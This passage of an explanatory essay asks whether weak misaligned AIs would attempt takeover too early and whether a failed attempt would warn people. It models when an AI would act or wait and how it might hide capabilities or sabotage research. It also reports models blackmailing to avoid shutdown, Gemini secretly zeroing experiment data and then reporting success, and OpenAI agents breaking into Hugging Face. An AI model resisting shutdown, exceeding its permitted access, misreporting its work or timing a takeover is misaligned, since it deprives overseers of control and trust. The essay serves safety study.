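Now suppose peaceful cooperation is worth 0.1 to the AI as long as it never attempts a takeover. It might value the work it did, for example, or expect people to grant some of its wishes. Waiting is then worth 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.125, and the threshold rises to about 13%.

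| What the AI expects | Value of waiting | Acts now if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement is worth nothing | 0.03 | 3% |
| Cooperation is worth 0.1 | 0.125 | about 13% |
| Cooperation is worth 0.1 and a failed attempt −0.5 | 0.115 | 41% |
| Replacement is worth nothing in itself, but successors have a 60% chance of a takeover worth 0.5 to this AI | 0.315 | about 32% |

The last row shows how much the threshold depends on whether successive AIs share aims. If a successor's takeover were worth as much to the AI as its own, the threshold would be 60%, and it wouldn't matter to the AI that people were about to replace it. All these numbers are invented, and a real AI may not reason like this.

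### What behaving well is worth

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists five things that determine whether a takeover attempt is rational for an AI:

- how satisfied it would be with its best option that doesn't involve a takeover
- how much it would value the world after a successful takeover
- how reluctant it is to do what the plan requires, such as lying or killing
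- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how much it would dislike having tried and failed

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that takeover would be very easy and that the AI could choose among many ways of doing it. Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has done so. This makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over. Carlsmith compares this AI to a person who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the next week with their family. Spending a month taking over the world would make the person surer of the paperclip, but they would miss the week with their family.

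A weak AI is in a similar position, because a takeover attempt would be risky and might damage whatever it wanted to control. Even a modest reward for cooperating could deter it, but a fixed reward is less of a deterrent as the AI gets stronger. In the worked example, an AI that values cooperation at 0.1 should wait if its chance of success is 5%, but not if it is 20%.

Carlsmith's framework also includes conditions an AI must meet before this calculation matters. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to help, and it must be coherent enough to stick to its plan. He illustrates the second with a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. Waiting also requires coherence, since the AI has to decide to wait again every time an opportunity comes up.

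Waiting is difficult for an unreliable AI with many copies. Suppose a model has good reason to wait but still makes a bid for power in one conversation out of a million. If it has ten million conversations a day, it will make about ten attempts daily. Most of these would be feeble, and people might mistake them for ordinary errors.

### When people might strike first

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a similar choice over many time steps. The AI earns one unit of reward at each step and values each future step 1% less than the one before. If there is a 1% chance at every step that people shut it down, a lifetime of cooperation is worth about 50 units. Seizing control removes the risk of shutdown and is worth 99 units, minus a one-time loss of reward. The AI therefore prefers to seize control unless that loss is more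 than about 49 units.

Saklakov assumes that a confrontation always succeeds, which isn't true of a weak AI. If confrontation carries no penalty and a failed attempt is worth nothing, the AI needs at least a 51% chance of success to prefer confrontation. If the risk of shutdown rises to 10% per step, cooperation is worth only about nine units and a 9% chance is enough. An AI that is getting stronger also has a reason to delay an attack that is worth making, but the model leaves this out because the AI's position never improves.

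In both models, threatening to switch the AI off could backfire if the AI has little to lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a possible security dilemma. People might fear that AI would gain the upper hand, while AI expected them to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. Saklakov similarly finds no stable peace if the AI loses nothing by attacking, because people who realize this will act first.

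People can still make an attack less attractive without threatening the AI. Better security lowers the attack's chance of success, and better treatment raises the value of cooperating.

### Misjudged abilities

Carlsmith assumes the AI judges its chances of success fairly well. Jaggedness makes that assumption less likely to hold, because an AI can be excellent at the work a plan requires but poor at judging whether the plan will succeed.

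Suppose a takeover plan depends on hacking, planning and persuasion. The AI correctly puts its chances at 95% for the hacking and 80% for the planning. It thinks it has a 20% chance of persuading the people it needs, but the true figure is 1.3%. Multiplying the three chances, it estimates that the plan has about a 15% chance of success, when the true chance is about 1%. If it needs at least a 13% chance of success to act, it will act, while an AI that judged its own abilities more accurately would wait.

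Overconfidence about the future would do little to restrain the AI. If it also believed it was certain to win later, the threshold would rise only from 12.5% to 14.5%, because it would still expect people to replace it before then.

Experiments show language models overestimate themselves. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of tasks. The estimates were most accurate when the researchers asked the agent to look for bugs in the work. An AI planning a takeover might similarly improve its estimate by looking for reasons the plan would fail.

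*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether overconfidence leads to bad decisions. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts to write short programs, which it could accept or decline. A model earned a dollar if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost a dollar if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them.

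Every model was overconfident, even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to accept only about half of the contracts, while GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit. Given the models' estimates of their chances, their decisions were roughly rational. The AI in the takeover example makes the same mistake, weighing its options sensibly but starting from a wrong estimate.

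In a separate test on longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. An AI that started a risky plan might therefore miss the signs that it should stop. It also couldn't practice as the models did with the contracts, since it might not get another chance after a failed takeover.

These results come from programming tasks and from models that companies have since replaced. They don't show how accurately an AI would estimate a very small chance of success. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models tended to avoid risk, which would make them less likely to gamble on acting early. Rabanser and colleagues later found that newer models are better at estimating their overall chance of success.

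Barkan and colleagues think AI's poor self-knowledge limits the current risk from several kinds of misalignment, but that this self-knowledge could improve quickly. Better self-knowledge would make premature takeover attempts rarer and later attempts more dangerous. It would also help an AI hide its strength on tests. To get a particular low score, the AI has to know which questions it can answer, and an overconfident one would score noticeably lower than it meant to.

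### Is there a range in which AI would fail visibly?

Some people doubt that we will see a failed takeover. One forum writer argued that very few levels of ability lie between an AI too weak to do anything frightening and one too strong to fail, and that systems in that range would probably realize they were in it and wait. The writer put the chance of the main exception, an AI that gambles on a small chance of success because it has little to gain by waiting, at about 5%.

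The first of this argument's two claims looks weaker for uneven AI. The invented AI with five ability scores became good enough at hacking seven years before it would be good enough at physical work. If a takeover required every ability, the AI would spend those years able to do alarming damage but unable to take over. The range between those two levels is narrow only if abilities rise together, if a few strong ones are enough for a takeover, or if progress is very fast. The forum post about weak agents acknowledges the last possibility, in which AI goes from 25% of human ability to 300% too quickly for anyone to see a failure in between.

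The 2026 break-ins by versions of Claude also suggest that the range has some width, since METR still considered the risk from Anthropic's models low, mainly because their abilities were limited.

The second claim, that AIs in this range would know to wait, depends on their having good judgment. One reader of a related post expected an AI with more than about a 5% chance of taking over to behave quite rationally, but thought weaker ones might be reckless. Another reader replied that training might not make an AI as rational about its own values and future self as it is about other things, because little of its ordinary work requires that.

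An AI could also alarm people without trying to take over the world. One reply to the narrow-range argument predicted that AI employees would embezzle money and AI assistants would threaten their users. Companies would gradually remove these failures, which might leave only misaligned AIs that wait before acting. If so, a decline in crude attempts would not show that AIs had stopped wanting power.

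### The Leeroy Jenkins principle

Even if most AIs judged their chances of taking over accurately, the first attempt would come from the one that most overestimated its chances. A blogger called this the Leeroy Jenkins principle, after a video-game player who charges into battle while his team is still discussing its plan.

The blogger simulated 1,000 AIs that are secretly plotting to take over. Each needs ten years to prepare but must estimate this for itself. The estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. Most are reasonable, but the first attack usually comes after a little less than four years, because the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first. With ten AIs, the first attack comes after about seven and a half years. With three, the first attacker has a fair chance of being ready.

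The simulation treats each AI's mistakes as independent, but real models tend to make the same ones. If the 1,000 AIs' errors were as correlated as those in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (0.77), the first attack would come after about seven years on average. That is still three years too early, but the AIs might also all err in the other direction and wait too long.

One failed takeover attempt could set off others. Suppose a second AI initially expects a 50% chance that people will replace it, values cooperation at 0.1, and has a 60% chance of success later. It would attack immediately only if its current chance of success were above 35%. If another AI's failure convinces it that replacement is 95% likely, that threshold falls to about 13%. An AI with a 20% chance of succeeding immediately would then switch from waiting to attacking.

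The principle applies only to AIs that want to take over, and the simulation assumes there are 1,000 of them. If few AIs want to take over, none of those few may be careless. If progress is fast enough, a capable AI could also arrive and succeed before an earlier one reached the date it had mistakenly set for its attack.

### Would a weak AI give itself away first?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested another reason to doubt that an AI could hide bad aims until it was strong. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that an AI with limited computing power would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because the values are complicated and so is keeping up lies about them. He concluded that an AI that people taught carefully until it reached human level would probably hold the values it appeared to hold.

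According to *Treacherous Turn*, people sometimes call Goertzel's scenario a "sordid stumble", in contrast to Bostrom's turn. One reason for doubt given on the same page is that many tasks reward an AI for being more capable in general, while relatively few reward it for having exactly the goals people have.

To deceive people, an AI also only has to behave acceptably in the situations they check, not imitate human values in every detail. o3's growing tendency to side with its grader shows that training can encourage something like this. Goertzel's point is stronger for a long deception, in which each lie has to fit with the earlier ones. The point implies that people would catch a weak AI lying, possibly well before it tried to seize anything.

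### Quieter options

A weak AI has options besides attacking and waiting. *Making deals with early schemers*, from Redwood Research, describes CoCo-Q, a fictional AI model from 2028 that wants power but knows it can't get it. CoCo-Q mostly does what people ask. It finds security holes in its data center but doesn't use them, because none is promising enough as a route to power to be worth the risk of getting caught. It subtly sabotages research that might expose it when it can, and its successor later seizes power.

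In this story people never get a warning, even though the early AI is misaligned, weak and about to be replaced. Redwood Research thinks people could change the outcome by offering such an AI something it wants in return for help, such as admitting its aims or pointing out security holes. In one example from Redwood's post, an early AI that sabotages people has a 1% chance of gaining control, and later AIs have a 49% chance. If the early AI cooperates, it has no chance of gaining control, but the chance that people stay in control rises from 50% to 90%.

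If the AI cared only about its own share of control and fully trusted the offer, a payment worth a little over 1% of what a takeover is worth to it would be enough, since 90% of that payment would exceed 1% of the takeover's value. If it thought people had only a 10% chance of keeping their word, they would have to offer about 11%. Redwood Research considers making credible promises the main obstacle. *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* mostly agrees but considers the problem easier to solve than earlier writers did.

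### Has any AI tried?

An incident counts as a premature takeover attempt only if the AI seeks lasting power that its task doesn't require, does so against people's wishes, and chooses its actions because they would bring that power. None of the real incidents described here clearly meets all three conditions.

The earliest possible examples of a weak misaligned AI acting too early come from simulations. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2025 tests, in which a model read a fictional company's emails and could learn that people were about to replace it with an agent that had different goals. A misaligned AI has most reason to hurry in that situation. Some models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* recalls that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2019 that such fears belonged in "a fantasy world".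 But a model may resist replacement in a test just so that it can finish its current work.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a more patient kind of misbehavior. In a simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove an AI model's ability to report on itself, but the project leader overruled it. Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job, people would restart it. Instead, it replaced some of the data with zeros so that the experiment would appear to run normally but do nothing. It then reported success, but admitted what it had done when the project leader asked directly.

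Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Another model, Kimi K2.6, hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues had searched for a situation that would provoke such behavior, and Gemini wrote in 12 runs that it might be in a test. The sabotage shows that a model can compare open resistance with a hidden alternative and choose the hidden one. Gemini was protecting a model's ability to object and gained no lasting control, so the sabotage wasn't a bid for power. Its quick confession is closer to Goertzel's stumble.

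Lynch and colleagues also describe a real case. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. This was coercion of a real person, and a poor tactic, but the agent was only trying to get one piece of code accepted. Similarly, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers, although they used abilities that an AI seeking power would also need.

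The lack of a clear attempt to gain power is evidence against impatient AIs, but not against patient ones. Suppose we initially consider three possibilities equally likely: current AIs don't want power, want it and are impatient, or want it and are patient. If there was a 90% chance that impatient AIs would have made an attempt that people noticed, seeing none reduces the probability of impatience from 33% to about 5%. The other two possibilities rise to about 48% each, since the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

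A clearer case would be an agent that secretly copied itself to outside servers when its task gave it no reason to, or altered a successor's training to preserve its own aims. Investigators would also want to know whether it did this in different settings and continued after the original task ended.

Researchers could test the reasons for acting early more directly by giving agents in a simulated company a chance to gain lasting access to its computers, and varying what the agents learn about their future. Some agents would expect to be replaced the next day and some in a year, by successors with the same aims or different ones. Others would hear that people planned to keep a promise to them. If agents tried to gain access more often when replacement was close and their successors had different aims, and less often when cooperation benefited them, their behavior would fit the act-now-or-wait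 model. Asking them beforehand how likely they were to succeed would show how many failures came from misjudgment. The results would mean little if the agents realized they were being tested, because an AI that was good at waiting would also wait during a test.

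## Whether a failed attempt would serve as a warning

An AI that tried to seize power too early might show people the danger while they could still act. AI safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that leads people to act against a larger danger. If weak AIs are likely to provide one, their weakness protects people both by making the attempt fail and by giving them a chance to build better defenses against stronger AIs. But a failed attempt gives no later protection if people overlook it or draw the wrong lesson.

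### From a failure to a safer world

Four things have to happen between a failed attempt and a safer world:

- Somebody notices the attempt.
- Whoever notices it recognizes misalignment and doesn't dismiss it as a bug.
- People outside the company believe them.
- Developers or governments respond in a way that reaches the cause.

Even if each of these four had a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones had, the chance of all four happening would be only about 24%.

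A failed attempt can be hard to notice. Anthropic only discovered in August 2026 a break-in that one of its models had carried out in January. A company that does notice an attempt may prefer to keep quiet, since the news could bring bad publicity and tighter rules for its research. Outsiders also get most of their evidence from the company. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, warns that developers still have considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny.

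### How unreliability cuts both ways

An unreliable AI is more likely to misjudge its chances, bungle the attempt and leave evidence behind. But people already know that it bungles ordinary work, so they could easily explain the evidence as another mistake. When Claudius told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, it looked like a mistake rather than embezzlement.

Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that such a model would have a 50% chance of doing something alarming within a year. If a harmless model would have only a 5% chance of doing the same thing, seeing it should raise their estimate to 53%. If harmless models are so erratic that they would have a 40% chance, the estimate should rise only to 12%. Erratic models produce more alarming events, but people can learn less from each one.

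Many coordinated steps toward one goal, or a sustained effort to hide them, is hard to explain as a malfunction. A clumsy takeover attempt is less likely to include either.

### The hopeful case

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on an online forum, argues that a warning shot is more likely than earlier discussions implied, though it doesn't claim that one is likely. Its author thinks it has become less plausible that AI would seem fine until people suddenly lost control. Frequent replacement and overconfidence could make a misaligned model act too early. If progress stalls or slows, there is also more time for something to go visibly wrong before any AI is strong enough to win.

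The post argues that governments find it hard to justify regulating an abstract danger in advance. Responding to a real failure that had already happened would be easier to justify, so mandatory oversight, or even a pause in AI development, might then become open to discussion. The post cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an example of someone who could be persuaded. He had said that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

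The author expects any warning to be ambiguous and thinks people could easily respond badly. The main proposal is therefore to make predictions and commitments beforehand. People who have already agreed how to respond to a certain kind of event are less likely to panic or to reinterpret it to suit themselves.

Preparation has risks, because people who hope for a warning may exaggerate weak evidence or even try to manufacture an incident. According to the post, any work on the subject should explicitly discourage both. One reader worried that everyone will stop listening if AI safety researchers raise too many alarms.

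### The doubtful case

Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make the kind of mistake that lets people stop it at the last second. A visible disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, so people might respond only to the danger from weak AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

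They also expect people to get used to alarming behavior. An AI might first try to escape only occasionally, in an artificial test. A slightly more determined attempt later would get little attention, and so would a competent one after that.

Habituation can cancel out the advantage of many warnings. If each event independently had a 10% chance of prompting an effective response, 20 events would give an 88% chance that at least one did. If people's growing familiarity halved that chance after every event, the overall chance could not exceed about 19%, however many events there were.

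Other advocates of halting AI development have listed what a successful warning would need. It would have to come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. The public would have to blame AI for it and become more hostile to AI development as a result, and someone would need to have a suitable policy ready. An AI-assisted pandemic might fail as a warning because nobody could prove where the disease came from. A cyberattack might fail because it would increase demand for AI that defends against such attacks. These writers think it quite plausible that no event will meet all these conditions.

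Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with COVID. Scientists still dispute whether the virus leaked from a laboratory, but one might have expected even the possibility to end the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, that research was continuing largely unhindered around the world. A comment on Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that the pandemic turned many Americans against vaccines.

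### Fixing the symptom

Even a quick response to a failed attempt may leave the underlying problem in place. When fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and to change the design. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which can't trace bad behavior to its cause in the same way and instead retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare.

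Retraining a misaligned AI that had acted too early might remove only its crude attempts, leaving a model that still has the same aim but waits to act on it. Retraining might also remove the aim itself, but people could tell which had happened only if they could test for the aim separately.

### Two warnings from 2025

No AI has clearly made a bid for power, so the best available evidence of how people might respond to such a bid is how they have reacted to other alarming AI behavior.

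In Anthropic's 2025 simulations, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic published the results itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe humanity's response to this and similar behavior as "a collective shrug". People could point out that the behavior happened only some of the time, in contrived situations, and that the models might have been playing a role.

In September 2025, a bipartisan US bill included loss of control among the possible AI incidents that the Department of Energy might need to evaluate. This shows that the idea had reached Congress, but not that the blackmail tests were the reason.

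The other 2025 example, sycophancy, harmed people outside the laboratory. A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them too readily, even when they are delusional. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the problem persisted months after a series of high-profile cases in which it led to psychosis and suicide, although companies had tried to train it away. Nobody could dismiss these cases as contrived. But a chatbot that agrees too much doesn't look like one that seeks power, so even a strong reaction might have done little to reduce the risk of takeover.

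### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is a much stronger test. According to Redwood Research, which investigated the attack with METR, about 1,200 OpenAI agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

People had earlier chances to notice the problem. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's May report on four AI companies, including OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI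 Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that when the agents reached Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's staff didn't know for several days.

Usage restrictions on other AI models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the attack, so the company used a model running on its own computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, considers it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without that analysis.

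In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first treated the attack mainly as a security issue and only later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

The agents' messages are hard to explain as a simple malfunction. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognized that hacking real companies was outside their assignment, but most continued. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing the same. A few considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

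Some commentators still objected to calling the agents rogue. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) says the word unhelpfully treats software as a person. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, thinks it can distract from the people who gave a system its instructions and powers, and notes that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. These objections are a good reason to hold companies responsible, but they don't make the attack a bug, because a model can be misaligned without being anything like a person.

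Outsiders got unusually good evidence. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and the company shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied a fuller set in mid-August, after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. Even so, CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

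### What people did about it

Much of the industry's first reaction to the Hugging Face breach fits the view that a failed attempt might not serve as a warning. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that models with advanced hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Within a week of the disclosure, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyberdefense. Many of them had also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban AI models that anyone can download.

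OpenAI's investigation also raises the question of whether a fix would address the cause or only the symptom. The company found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. If the same reduction had applied in July, the models themselves would have been no different, but about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700, and seven might have been enough to break in. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

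The US government responded mostly with voluntary measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that at the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

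In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling rogue-agent incidents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Some people demanded prison for the developers responsible (Mawson, 2026, *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*).

The break-in did not cause all of this activity. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump had already signed an order in June creating a framework for the federal government to vet powerful models.

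The clearest evidence that a failed attempt would serve as a warning is that Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), cited the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing AI progress. The other was AI's growing ability to build its successors. He thought people could easily dismiss the attack because nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal and it could seem like one company's failure. But he worried that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might take over computers across the entire internet.

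On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's main training stage by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred. So we can't count the delay as a direct response to a warning shot. This is still compatible with what Amodei wrote in September, since the attack could have helped persuade him to slow down in general without triggering this delay.

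Some people also thought it was a small step. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Anthropic's direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He thinks a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter.

The record so far doesn't fully support either side. The break-in drew a serious response, and within seven weeks OpenAI and outside investigators had publicly described it as misalignment. But most of the measures that followed were voluntary, and some of the industry used the attack to argue for more AI.

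### Borrowing from intelligence work

Deciding in advance what would count as a warning could make people less likely to get used to each new incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes doing this with "indications and warning", a method intelligence agencies use to track emerging threats. Analysts list the signs they would expect if a threat were developing, then record which ones appear.

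The institute calls a possible sign an indicator and documented evidence of it an indication. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift from aligned behavior. It defines warning levels by where and how often these appear.

| Level | What people have observed |
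|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections don't work and harm occurs at scale |

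The institute had already found examples of all seven indicators, in real use as well as in experiments. The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it reached a real company and probably involved several indicators, which suggests Level 4. Analysts would need a rule for tests that end up affecting the real world.

The scale also can't detect an AI that behaves well while it waits. It measures how widely bad behavior has spread, not whether the AI could win. Its main benefit would be to commit people to a response before they know which company an incident will embarrass. That would require an agreed consequence for each level, such as outside investigation at Level 3 or a halt to certain training at Level 4.

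### What each side thinks would be enough

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that a public display of misalignment could be a sufficient warning if people had already worked out how to interpret it and what to do. A later commenter thought the Hugging Face attack was the kind of event the post described, and that people would have been better able to use it if they had prepared more. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

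Others have asked for stronger evidence. One forum writer thought it would be enough to catch an AI subverting security to copy itself to outside computers, because this would show technical skill and misalignment. Another reader doubted that politicians and the public would act unless many people died or the economy suffered badly. Some people would still be hard to persuade. In one study, skeptics expected that discovering an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise their estimate of catastrophic risk from 0.1% to 1%.

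The advocates of a halt who listed the tests for a warning think visible disruption matters more than technical sophistication. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States, made a much stronger impression than more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid. An AI attack with similar effects would get people's attention, but they might respond by buying more AI for defense.

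Yudkowsky and Soares can imagine a minor disaster leading to a ban on superintelligence, even if the AI responsible was nowhere near superintelligent. They compare this to the US invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks, an invasion some officials had already wanted. A ban would follow only if people in governments around the world already wanted one and had a plan ready. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore urge them to act now instead of waiting for a disaster.

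Lifland's plan is to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects a pause and proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on the speed of development. METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of serious misbehavior.

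Even before there is agreement on any of these plans, a company could promise to stop a test and call in outside investigators whenever a model escapes its test environment. If OpenAI had made and kept that promise, it would have stopped the evaluation in late May, about six weeks before it started the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack.
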